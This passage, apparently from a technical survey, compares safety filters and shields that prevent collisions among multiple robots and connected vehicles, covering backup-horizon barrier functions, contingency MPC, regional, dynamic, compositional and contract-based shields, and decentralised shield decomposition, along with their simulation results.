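The simplest filter of this type, *model predictive shielding*, passes the nominal action if the check succeeds and otherwise applies the backup manoeuvre. A robot may therefore jump from full speed to full braking when a slight correction would have been enough. Xu and colleagues' *backup-horizon CBF* uses the same kind of prediction but searches for the smallest sufficient correction.

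Their method is for connected cars that follow known routes. The backup manoeuvre is to brake as hard as possible while steering back towards the centre of the lane. For each pair of vehicles, and for each vehicle and lane edge, the filter predicts the manoeuvre in steps of 0.1 seconds until everything has stopped. The *backup value* B is the smallest predicted clearance minus the required minimum. If the required minimum were zero, the robot driving towards the wall at 2 m/s would have B = 0.5 m at a distance of 2.5 m and B = −0.5 m at 1.5 m.

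The *certified set* contains the joint states that are safe now and in which no backup value is negative. To stay in it, the filter requires

B at the next step ≥ (1 − λ) × B now,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, an action may use up at most half of the remaining reserve. With λ = 1, the next backup value only has to be nonnegative, which is the test that model predictive shielding applies.

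This holds because, if all vehicles brake now, the rest of the predicted manoeuvre does not change, so no backup value falls and braking satisfies every condition. Any other action that the filter approves also leaves every backup value nonnegative, so the same argument applies at the next step.

### Dividing the clearance along one direction

So far the condition applies to the joint action of all vehicles. To divide it among them, each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step. A vehicle's backup manoeuvre depends only on these and on fixed parameters such as its size and brakes, so every neighbour can calculate it.

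For each future moment in the prediction, the two vehicles of a pair compute the direction that best separates their braking rectangles. Both arrive at the same direction and measure their deviations from the braking prediction along it, as in the 0.05 m example. Their joint *budget* for that moment is

gap between the braking predictions − required clearance − (1 − λ)B.

Suppose the vehicles' predicted positions are 1.1 m apart at their closest, the required clearance is 0.1 m and λ is 0.5. Then B = 1 m, and the budget at that moment is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.5 m. At another moment, when the predicted gap is 3.1 m, the budget is 2.5 m. If vehicle i has a responsibility share of 0.8, its action may bring it up to 0.4 m closer to vehicle j at the moment of closest approach than braking would, and vehicle j may come up to 0.1 m closer.

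Together they use at most 0.5 m, so at least 0.6 m remains along the common direction, and the true distance cannot be smaller than this. After subtracting the required 0.1 m, the new backup value is at least 0.5 m, which satisfies the condition. The argument works for any shares that add up to one. A vehicle also always has an admissible action of its own, because if it brakes, its deviation is zero, which is within any share.

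Xu and colleagues give the larger share of the budget to the vehicle that has the other one in front of it. Vehicle i gets a share of (f_i + L)/(f_i + f_j + 2L), where f_i is how far ahead of vehicle i the other vehicle lies, or zero if it is behind, and L is 4.6 m, the length of a car. A car 10 m behind another gets about 76% of the budget. The car in front gets the rest but needs little of it, because it is driving away. Like other fixed shares, these still rule out some safe combinations of actions.

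The exact conditions are too irregular for a quadratic program, so the filter solves an approximate program to get a candidate action, then tests it against the exact conditions. If the candidate fails, the filter tries up to three times to repair it, and if no repair passes, the vehicle brakes. An error in the approximation can cause unnecessary braking but cannot void the guarantee. Kim and colleagues' robots also brake when their programs have no solution, but nothing ensures that they still have room to stop.

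### How the filters compare

Xu and colleagues tested the filters in simulation on two real road layouts in Aachen, Germany, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection without traffic lights. They took ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often, and ran each for three simulated minutes on each map. A run left the certified set if the planned braking would at some point have broken a required clearance. The fallback figures are the number of times a vehicle switched to its backup manoeuvre per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

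| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| One-step condition with exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 15.8 ms |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon and half split | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
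| Backup-horizon CBF with half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 14.2 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-horizon CBF, central | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
| Backup-horizon CBF with simplified shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 9.0 ms |
| Backup-horizon CBF, decentralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

The length of the look-ahead made the most difference. All five filters with a one-step condition allowed collisions, with the worst allowing 1.22 per kilometre. These filters had to relax their constraints in 18% to 59% of steps, and each of their collisions followed a step in which the program had no solution. More accurate vehicle shapes did not make up for the short look-ahead. Vehicles collided 0.61 times per kilometre with exact shapes and a one-step condition, but never with simplified shapes and a full braking prediction.

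The mixed term had a smaller effect. With the half split, four runs left the certified set, but no collision followed. The half split may therefore often be good enough in practice, though it no longer gives a guarantee. The older fixed-horizon filter left the certified set in 14 runs, but it also uses the half split, so its horizon may not be the only cause.

Model predictive shielding was as safe as the backup-horizon CBF and kept its guarantee in every run. It triggered the backup manoeuvre about twenty times as often, but almost as many vehicles reached their destinations, 1.18 per second compared with 1.20 for the CBF. The more elaborate CBF's main benefit in this test was therefore fewer emergency stops. Without any filter, only 0.87 vehicles per second arrived, because collisions cut journeys short.

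The central version fell back more often than the decentralised one, partly because a failed check makes it brake both vehicles of a pair, whereas a decentralised filter can switch only its own vehicle to the fallback. The central version was also too slow for teams of 20 or more vehicles, where it needed more than the 100 ms between steps. The decentralised filter took 3.3 ms on average with two vehicles and 8.0 ms with fifty. The increase is small because a vehicle only has to consider neighbours it could reach before both have stopped, and vehicles drive more slowly in dense traffic. In the densest traffic, vehicles with the decentralised filter were on average at most 5% slower than under central control.

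Xu and colleagues designed the winning filter and tuned all the others, although they chose each one's settings with safety as the first priority. The times for the decentralised filters are estimates that assume one processor per vehicle and exclude communication.

### Training with a longer look-ahead

The backup value can also help a policy learn to drive safely. Xu and colleagues trained policies without a filter and penalised each action by how far it violated the backup condition. On the training map, these policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre, compared with 0.71 for policies that learned from a one-step barrier condition and 0.86 for those that learned from a common time-to-collision rule. On the other map, the best method's rate rose to 0.59, so the policies still needed a filter on unfamiliar roads.

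In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the ten unsafe policies further with the filter switched on. Each policy trained once on its own map and once on the other, 20 runs in all, and no vehicle collided during this training. With the filter then removed, the vehicles collided 0.04 times per kilometre, down 95% from 0.89. Further training without a filter, using the time-to-collision rule, reduced the rate only to 0.59, and the vehicles collided 2.29 times per kilometre during that training.

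This looks very different from the result of Gadipudi and colleagues, whose policy collided in 98% of episodes once they removed its filter. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues reduced the reward in proportion to how much the filter changed each action, so unsafe proposals no longer earned as much as safe ones. However, the two teams used different learning algorithms and tasks, and Xu and colleagues did not report a run with the filter but without this penalty.

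Policies trained with model predictive shielding and the same penalty also ended at 0.04 collisions per kilometre, so the backup-horizon CBF had no special advantage in training. When the backup-horizon filter was turned back on, it changed 6.1% of the retrained policies' actions, down from 13.7% before retraining, and fallbacks dropped from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

### Replaying a real roundabout

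To compare their system with human drivers, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of the same roundabout. They picked 112 periods when only cars and vans were on the road, which contained 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. They replaced every vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time and speed and took the same route. The retrained policies drove the simulated vehicles with the filter on.

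No vehicle collided or touched a lane edge, and all stayed in the certified set throughout. The median journey took 10.3 seconds, 14% less than the human drivers' 12.0 seconds. Most of the gain came at the roundabout entry, where 2.0% of the simulated vehicles stopped, compared with 13.8% of the human-driven ones.

The simulated vehicles saved this time partly by disregarding the right of way, which the filter does not include. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a car that would arrive in 3.89 seconds, while the policies had an even chance at 1.39 seconds. In one case, the car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let the other in. The simulated vehicles also knew each other's routes, which human drivers have to guess. Their ride was rougher, with typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) nearly four times as high.

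No person drove alongside the simulated vehicles, so the replay does not show how the filter would work in mixed traffic. The guarantee requires every vehicle to run the filter and to receive every broadcast reliably and without delay. Pedestrians and cyclists do neither, and Xu and colleagues excluded them from the recordings.

All the experiments were simulations in which the vehicles moved exactly according to the filter's equations, so they did not test what happens when a tyre slips or a brake responds late. Even with a perfect model, the proof covers only the instants when the filter runs. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 m between one instant and the next, and the required clearance between vehicles is 10 cm.

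### Reserving room to stop without messages

A backup manoeuvre can work without a broadcast. For identical round robots with equal shares and λ = 1, the backup-horizon conditions reduce to an earlier method by Schildbach. In that method, each robot stays on its own side of a plane midway between the two braking positions, and the robots do not communicate.

*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) extends this idea to robots with more complicated dynamics. It uses *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each robot makes two plans that begin with the same action. One takes it towards its goal, and the other, the *contingency plan*, brings it to a safe stop. This method chooses the robot's path itself, whereas a filter corrects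 the actions proposed by a separate controller.

Each robot reserves a disc around itself that is large enough to stop in, and its contingency plan must stay inside that disc. Robots can't collide as long as their discs don't overlap. But the discs have to move with the robots, and two discs that move independently could overlap.

Studt and Schildbach prevent this with a rule that every robot follows. After each step, a robot computes a new disc to reserve. If this disc would overlap any other robot's new or old disc, the robot keeps its old one. Otherwise, it switches to the new one. This keeps the discs of any two robots separate. If both robots keep their old discs, these were already separate. If both switch, they have checked their new discs against each other. If only one switches, it has checked its new disc against the other's old one.

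A robot that keeps its old disc can still carry out the rest of its contingency plan there. Before a robot takes a step that moves it to a new disc, the method requires the rest of the plan to fit in that disc as well. The robot therefore has a plan it can carry out in either case, which gives recursive feasibility.

The robots need no messages, because each can observe the others' positions and velocities and apply the same rule to them. They have to remember the previous discs, because a robot's current state does not show whether it has kept an old one. A robot that joins later lacks this memory and has to assume a larger disc wherever it is unsure.

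Circular discs take up a lot of space. In the simulations, a robot with a radius of 0.2 m, driving at 3 m/s and braking at 3.5 m/s², needs a disc with a radius of about 1.8 m. Even two robots driving in the same direction must reserve separate discs. The backup-horizon CBF can let them drive closer together because it compares where both would be at each moment while braking.

Studt and Schildbach simulated teams of 5, 10 and 20 robots, a narrow passage, and a team that robots joined and left during the run. None of the robots collided. Studt and Schildbach did not simulate measurement errors or disturbances, or compare their method with other filters. Their proof does not rule out a robot stopping permanently short of its goal if others keep blocking it.

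### Recovering after a violation

Both methods guarantee safety only for robots that start in a safe state. A car that joins a convoy too fast may already be unable to keep the required distance. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a distributed filter that guarantees recovery in this case.

At each step, the agents plan several steps ahead and compute the smallest total constraint violation they can achieve. They then look for the actions closest to the nominal ones that cause no more violation than that. If the smallest total is zero, the team is safe and stays safe. If it is positive but not too large, the team provably returns to the safe set.

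One agent's violation may grow as long as the team's total violation falls. A car in a convoy can therefore give up some of its safety distance so that a faster car behind it has room to slow down. It could not do this if every agent had to improve at every step.

Before a new agent joins, the team can run a check that predicts whether the team will recover and whether the temporary violations will stay within limits that each agent has set. The team refuses the agent's request to join unless the check predicts both.

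Ohnemus and colleagues simulated convoys of up to 40 vehicles whose controllers all constantly commanded hard acceleration. Two vehicles started in contact with the ones in front, and the filter still restored safe spacing. The agents needed an average of 15 rounds of calculation to solve the planning problem at each step. The estimated computing time hardly grew with convoy size, but it excludes the time spent sending messages, which could well be longer. By comparison, the backup-horizon CBF needs one broadcast per step.

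Ohnemus and colleagues also tested the method on miniature race cars, switching off the check on joining to create extreme situations. A fourth car approached a convoy of three at high speed and joined just before it would have hit the last one. The cars temporarily broke their distance and speed limits, then returned to safe driving without a collision. The same happened when the former leader dropped out and rejoined from behind. Because there were so few cars, the team used a central solver, so the trial supports the recovery method on real hardware but did not test the message exchange.

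## How can a shield be divided by region or by neighbourhood?

A central shield must cover every joint position of the robots, and the number of joint positions, like the number of joint actions, multiplies with each added robot. On a grid of 25 cells, two robots can stand in 600 combinations of cells and ten robots in about 12 trillion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed central shields for two robots on small maps but could not compute them for more robots. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore misreports this work when it cites it for the claim that two robots are already too many.

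Most of these combinations don't need a joint check, because robots at opposite ends of a map can't collide in the next step. Designers can therefore replace the central shield with smaller ones that each cover a region, a group of nearby robots or a single robot.

### Regional shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call their regional method *factored shielding* and explain it with a corridor of six cells. A blue robot stands in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. Each can move one cell left or right, or stay. One shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6.

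An algorithm computes each region's shield by solving a separate safety game before the robots set off. The shield's model allows up to a fixed number of robots in the region but isn't tied to particular ones, and any robot may request to enter or leave at any time. The size of each game therefore depends on the region and its maximum number of robots, not on the size of the team.

At each time step, the method goes through three phases:

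1. *Factorisation.* The program looks up which region each robot is in. If an action would take a robot across a border, the program turns it into a request to leave one region and a request to join the other.
2. *Shielding.* Each shield checks the actions and requests of all the robots in its region together. It replaces unsafe ones with a default safe action, which in the corridor is to stay.
3. *Coordination.* A robot crosses a border only if both shields approve. If either refuses, the robot takes the default action.

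Suppose the orange robot tries to move left from cell 4 into cell 3 while the blue robot stays in cell 3. The left shield rejects the request to join, because both robots would end up in the same cell. The right shield approves the request to leave, because leaving creates no danger on its side. The answers conflict, so the orange robot stays in cell 4.

This refusal could cause a collision on the right-hand side. Suppose a green robot in cell 5 tries to move into cell 4 at the same moment. If the right shield allowed the move on the assumption that the orange robot would leave, the two robots would collide. The safety game for each region therefore allows for the possibility that any request to leave will fail, and the right shield keeps the green robot out of cell 4 until the orange robot has gone.

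This caution slows the robots at borders. If all three robots want to move one cell left, a central shield can let them go together, but with regional shields the green robot has to wait a step.

### The first tests

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the method on four small maps with two robots each, using regions of 3 × 3 cells. The robots learned through CQ-learning, in which each robot takes the other into account only where conflicts occur. A robot lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot, and gained 100 for reaching the goal. The table shows averages from evaluation episodes after 1,000 training episodes. The robots never collided with each other under either kind of shield.

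| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, central | Steps, factored | Reward, no shield | Reward, central | Reward, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

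With factored shields, the robots took at most about two more steps than with a central shield. Their reward fell slightly on three maps and by almost half on the MIT map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that robots lose time when they switch between shields. But on the MIT map the robots took only 1.6 extra steps, each of which reduced the reward by one point, so most of the 36-point loss must have another cause, perhaps collisions with walls.

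A simpler algorithm, in which each robot learns independently, had no collisions on the MIT map even without a shield and earned 77.3 points, but it averaged 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map. Raising the penalty for collisions did not reliably prevent them. On both maps, some of the independent learners avoided the penalty by not pursuing their goals.

The MADDPG collision counts given earlier come from 20,000 training episodes on each of two navigation problems with four robots, which is too many for a central shield. With factored shields, the robots never collided. In the problem where unshielded robots collided more often, shielding lowered the reward.

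These tests from 2021 are small, and the method divides the computation more thoroughly than the information. All robots observe the full state. Each regional shield is in practice a small central filter that needs the proposed action of every robot in its region, and the two shields at a border must combine their outputs before any robot moves. The shields therefore have to stay in constant contact, and the tests assumed that this communication is instant.

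The regions also have to suit the task, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew them by hand. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that the method saves little computation unless very few robots ever interact. If ten robots can gather in one region, its shield has to cover all ten.

### Shields that merge and split

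Fixed borders cause delays wherever robots meet at one. Xiao and colleagues avoid this with *dynamic shields*, which are attached to robots instead of regions of the map. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states the robot can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the program groups the robots, for example by position. Robots that are close enough to collide get a merged shield that uses the states and proposed actions of the whole group. When they move apart, the shield splits again.

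In the corridor, the blue, orange and green robots would share one shield. It would have all three proposals at once and could let the robots move left together.

The program cannot compute these shields in advance because the groups keep changing. Instead, it computes each shield at run time by solving a small safety game that ends after k steps. It computes a new shield when the old one expires or when a robot is about to leave the area the shield covers. The method therefore works in unbounded spaces, where factored shielding fails because it has to compute shields for the entire space beforehand.

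The short look-ahead weakens the guarantee. Suppose a robot needs five steps to brake and its shield looks three steps ahead. The shield lets the robot drive towards a wall as long as the robot won't hit the wall within three steps. When the shield expires, the robot may be one step from the wall, and the next shield will have no safe action to allow. Xiao and colleagues prove that each shield is correct while it lasts, but their proof does not establish recursive feasibility, which would ensure that a safe action always remains for the next shield. Brorholt and colleagues make the same criticism. The problem doesn't arise for grid robots that can always stop immediately.

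Merging also brings back the original difficulty when robots crowd together. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all the robots gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield. They did not analyse how the computing time grows.

On grid maps with four robots, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but robots with dynamic shields reached their goals in fewer steps. The largest test had 12 robots with momentum in a continuous space. Shielded robots never collided in either of two tasks, while robots that were only penalised for unsafe behaviour averaged about 38 collisions in one task and 44 in the other. A CBF filter also prevented all collisions. Its average reward was slightly lower with 12 robots, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

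The shields in these tests used a known model of how the robots move. In another experiment, a neural network learned the model from 300,000 practice runs. With four to eight robots, the safety rate (the share of steps without a collision) fell but stayed above 90%, which still allows a collision in almost one step in ten. Xiao and colleagues did not address how errors in a learned model build up over several predicted steps.

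### One shield per robot

Brorholt and colleagues give every robot its own shield, and the robots don't need to exchange messages at run time. They use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique for proving that a large system is correct by checking its parts. For each part, the proof has the form "if assumption A holds, this part guarantees G". One part's guarantee can then serve as an assumption for another.

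Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and the other nine each choose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once per second. A car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 m and below 200 m.

For most of the cars, no individual shield can guarantee a safe gap in front, because the worst case includes being hit from behind. A car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and in this model a collision brings both cars to a standstill. The stationary car then can't get out of the way if the car in front reverses, which the model allows.

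The solution starts with the last car. Its shield guarantees that the car will never hit the one ahead, without relying on any other car's guarantee. The second-last car's shield can then assume that the last car will not hit it from behind, which removes the case that made its task impossible. This shield in turn guarantees that its car will not hit the third-last car, and so on to the front.

To compute a car's shield, the algorithm removes from the model all behaviour that the earlier guarantees rule out. It then reduces the model to what this car can observe and solves the usual safety game. An observation counts as safe only if every full state consistent with it is safe. The game has three variables regardless of how many cars are in the line.

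The guarantees must be ordered to avoid circular reasoning. Suppose car A guaranteed safety only if car B was safe, and car B only if car A was safe. If both crashed, neither would have broken its guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each guarantee depend only on earlier ones. They prove that the shields then keep the whole system safe, provided each local shield exists and the combined shield allows at least one action in every state.

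Dividing a shield makes it much faster to compute. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% done. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the divided one took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200 m, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars.

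The same division helps with learning. Brorholt and colleagues trained the cars one at a time from front to back. This works because the shields prevent collisions from behind, so a car's observations depend only on the traffic ahead of it. The shielded cars had no violations in the evaluation. The cars also had to keep the total gap small. It was 26,435 for the shielded cars and 16,854 for the best policy from MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training teams. However, the MAPPO cars had no shield and drove so close together that they risked a crash.

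In the other test, ten units of a chemical plant passed material to one another, and each could observe only a shared timer and its own tank level. Computing the shields took less than a second. Here the shielded units also had a lower cost, at 172 compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

The plant also shows why the method still needs a designer. The safety specification required that no tank overflow and that the two tanks supplying customers never run empty. One of these two could not meet its customer's peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so it had no valid shield of its own. Brorholt and colleagues added a guarantee that none of the other tanks would run empty either. They call finding such guarantees "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

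### Agreements that depend on one another

Some manoeuvres have no natural order. For example, four robots that fill a 2 × 2 square might try to move one cell clockwise together. Each move is safe only if the robot ahead moves too. Under an ordered method, the first robot can't rely on any other robot moving, so it has to stay. The robot behind it then has to stay too, and so do the other two.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows guarantees that depend on one another in a circle. The method checks the whole set of guarantees at once, which avoids the faulty reasoning in the example of cars A and B. A *contract* gives each robot an obligation in temporal logic, such as "always wait at this cell", and lets it rely on the obligations of all the others.

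In the earlier example of two robots on either side of an empty cell, shields that guard against anything the other robot might do would make both robots wait. A contract can require only one of them to wait. The other robot's list of safe actions can then include both waiting and entering, and every combination of the two robots' listed actions is safe.

Before a contract goes into use, an algorithm checks that the obligations together imply the safety requirement for the whole team and that the robots can meet them indefinitely. For the second check, it starts with all combinations of the robots' states and the status of their obligations, and removes every state in which an obligation is already broken. It also removes every state where it can't give each robot a non-empty list of actions such that any combination of choices from the lists leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until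 nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the contract is valid and each robot receives its own list of actions for every remaining state.

In the ring of four robots, each robot's list could contain only "move clockwise". The only possible combination of moves is then safe, although no robot could have justified its move on its own.

The program searches for contracts automatically, but only among combinations of short formulas, and keeps the valid ones in a library. During training, a selection rule tries different contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so each episode runs under a single valid contract. The robots have to agree on which contract is active, but they need no messages during an episode if each can work out its own list from the contract and its observations. The validity check doesn't ensure that they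 can, so Adalat and colleagues state this as an extra condition.

In three of the six tasks used to test the method, no ordinary factored shield could meet the requirement. In one of these, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal, so a shield that allows for the holders walking away can never let it through. Under the contract, the holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it pass.

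In the tasks where factored shields were possible, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with factored shields and came close to the result of a shielded controller that chose all actions centrally. Each result comes from only three training runs.

The number of valid contracts varied widely between tasks. For a line of cars based on the one Brorholt and colleagues used, the program tried 12,001 contracts and found 22 valid. In a task where robots had to collect food together, 390 of 4,097 were valid. For the pressure plates, the program considered only two contracts, so that task hardly tested the search.

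All six tasks had just two or three robots, and larger teams are difficult because the validity check works on the joint states of the whole team. This joint model grows exponentially, which is the problem the smaller shields were meant to avoid. Adalat and colleagues' line had three cars, with speeds of up to 2 m/s and gaps of up to 20 m. Brorholt and colleagues shielded ten cars, with speeds of up to 20 m/s and gaps of up to 200 m, but they had to supply and order the guarantees themselves.

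## Can shields work when agents neither talk nor see the same things?

Two agents, A and B, stand on either side of a doorway wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait, and they collide only if both go. A central shield can allow the other three joint actions.

Agents that choose independently can't keep all three safe joint actions, because "go" can be on only one agent's list of allowed actions. If B may only wait, A can go or wait. This leaves two of the three and gives A right of way.

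Adalat and colleagues search through contracts to find arrangements of this kind. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) split a finished central shield into one shield per agent. Unlike the factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, these shields need no messages at run time, but all agents must observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions.

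### Two conditions for acting alone

A shield is *Cartesian* if every combination of individually allowed actions is safe. The central shield for the doorway is not Cartesian, because either A or B may go, but not both. Some safety rules allow no independent choice at all. For example, if an even number of agents must press a button at each step, no agent can be free to choose whether to press it, because a change by any single agent breaks the rule.

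The second condition concerns the shield's memory. Many shields have an internal state, such as a count of how long a valve has been open. A central shield updates this state from the joint action, but each agent knows only its own action and the shared observation. A shield is *unambiguous* if each agent can always work out the next internal state from these.

Melcer and colleagues give an example in which several agents each control a valve and can see the flow through every valve, but not whether the others' valves are open. Sometimes no water flows through an open valve by chance, so an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether the valve is closed, and it may lose track of the shield's state. This can't happen if each observation occurs in only one internal state.

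### Splitting the central shield

The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues goes through every internal state of the central shield and every observation that can occur in it. For each pair, it builds the agents' lists as follows:

1. Pick any safe joint action and put each agent's part of it on that agent's list.
2. Take another action of one agent and combine it with everything on the other agents' current lists.
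3. Add the action if all these combinations are safe and the next observation will still identify the next internal state. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Continue until every action of every agent has had its turn.

At the doorway, the algorithm might start with both agents waiting. It then tries "go" for A. The only new combination is A going while B waits, which is safe, so the algorithm adds "go" to A's list. Next it tries "go" for B. One of the two new combinations would have both agents going, so the algorithm rejects it. If it had tried B's actions first, B would have received right of way.

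The algorithm can also reject an action because it fails the second condition. In an example with two agents that can each stay, move left or move right, the algorithm starts by allowing each agent only to stay. It adds "left" for the first agent and rejects "right" as unsafe. It also rejects "left" for the second agent, because the shield could then be in either of two internal states after the same observation. "Right" for the second agent meets both conditions, so the algorithm adds it. Each agent then has two allowed actions, and all four combinations are safe.

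Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields together enforce everything the central shield enforces, and that each agent always has at least one allowed action. An agent with right of way may not leave another agent without a safe action. Otherwise, the other agent must allow for anything the first might do.

A shield is *maximally permissive* if no other shield allows everything it allows and more. The algorithm guarantees this only if the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous. Otherwise, the result depends on arbitrary choices, such as the joint action the algorithm starts from. Suppose two agents can each choose X, Y or Z, and a joint action is safe if both choose X or if neither does. If the algorithm starts with both agents choosing X, it can't add anything, so it allows only one joint action. If it starts with both choosing Y, it adds Z for each agent and allows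 four.

### Why not search for the individual shields directly?

Individual shields can exist only if a central shield does, because together they would form one. Searching for individual shields without starting from a central one is much harder. Melcer and colleagues write that this problem may be *undecidable* in some cases, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every input.

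They base this on results about a related problem, in which an algorithm must construct programs for several processes that jointly satisfy a specification. Pnueli and Rosner proved that this problem is undecidable even for two processes, if each receives a different input and they cannot communicate, as *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) recounts.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. The specification requires both processes to write out a program's run, step by step, until it stops. Each process begins when it receives its own start signal. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) explains that the environment can vary the delay between the two start signals and check the outputs against each other,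 while neither process has information about the delay. This forces both processes to write out the true run, so they can satisfy the specification only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether suitable processes exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

The problem is difficult because each process knows something the other doesn't. According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), it is decidable if the processes can be ranked so that each one knows everything the next one knows.

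It is less clear what this means for shields, which have an easier job. A shield must prevent harm and leave every agent some action, but it does not have to ensure that a task can be finished. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) describes a similar problem in which several supervisors each block events in a system based on what they observe. An algorithm can decide whether suitable supervisors exist if they only have to keep the system safe, but the question becomes undecidable if the system must also always be able to complete its task. The cautious wording of Melcer and colleagues in 2022 therefore seems right.

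### Tests with a shared view

Melcer and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. The agents had to swap positions without entering the same cell or passing through each other. They used one shield, based only on the agents' relative positions, for all four maps. The central shield took about five minutes to compute on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

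The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions in each state, and the split shields allowed 22.07. The difference is small partly because the average covers all states, and most joint actions are safe in most of them. The split shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together, because the shields then let only one agent at a time move into a contested area.

Agents with either kind of shield never collided in testing. Agents without a shield collided up to 12.3 times per 100 episodes, depending on the map and starting positions, and never collided in two of the eight settings. The difference was larger during training, when agents still try many random actions. Melcer (2024) reports on a project poster that there were thousands of collisions in training without a shield and none with one.

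The agents usually earned about the same reward with split shields as with a central one. The main exception was the Pentagon map, where they earned 7 to 8 points less, out of about 89.

In a second test, two agents with momentum had to get past each other without colliding or moving more than 10 cells apart in either direction. In one version, they could see their relative position but not their relative speed. Starting from random positions, unshielded agents broke the safety rules 115.7 times per 100 episodes. The shields prevented every violation because they store earlier positions and can infer the agents' relative speed from them.

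In that version, agents earned more with split shields (80.5) than with a central one (70.8). The authors later suggested that such results may arise because a central shield can block an action at one moment and allow it at another, depending on something the agent can't observe, such as the other agent's choice. This makes the environment look inconsistent to the learning algorithm. A split shield depends only on information its agent has.

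Splitting a central shield among the agents removes the need for messages at run time, but the central shield must still be built first, so large teams are no easier to shield. Before simplification, the central shield for two agents with momentum had 170,348 states. Building a correct model for the shield is also difficult. Melcer and colleagues went through several versions, each with "subtle but serious bugs".

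### Agents that see different things

The method requires agents to share an observation, but they don't when each sees only its own surroundings. One agent may see another approaching without being seen itself. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to such cases. Its shields give each agent a list of actions that depends only on that agent's own observation. Because several states may look the same to an agent, every action on its list has to be safe in all of them.

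The method again starts from a central shield. For each state, it finds every way to divide the safe joint actions into one list per agent, where no list can be safely extended. The doorway has two such divisions, one that gives A right of way and one that gives it to B. The method then picks one division per state. An agent may take an action only if it is on the agent's list in every state that could have produced its current observation.

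This last step can leave an agent with no permitted action. Suppose two agents must each press a red or a blue button. In one state they must press the same colour, and in another they must press different ones. Agent A can tell the states apart, but agent B can't.

If A always presses red, B must press red in the first state and blue in the second, so no button is on B's list in both states. If B always presses red instead, A can press red in the first state and blue in the second, and the agents are safe. The agent that sees more therefore has to adapt to a predictable choice by the agent that sees less.

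The simplest version of the method picks the divisions arbitrarily and fails if any list is empty. Trying all combinations is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues instead translate the choice into a *SAT problem*, a set of true-or-false variables whose values must satisfy a set of rules. The rules require one division for each state, remove the actions that division excludes, and require at least one action for every observation. Programs called SAT solvers can often handle millions of such variables.

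An agent can also use its earlier observations. For example, it can work out another agent's speed from two successive positions, but not from one. To allow this, the method treats the last few observations as one longer observation.

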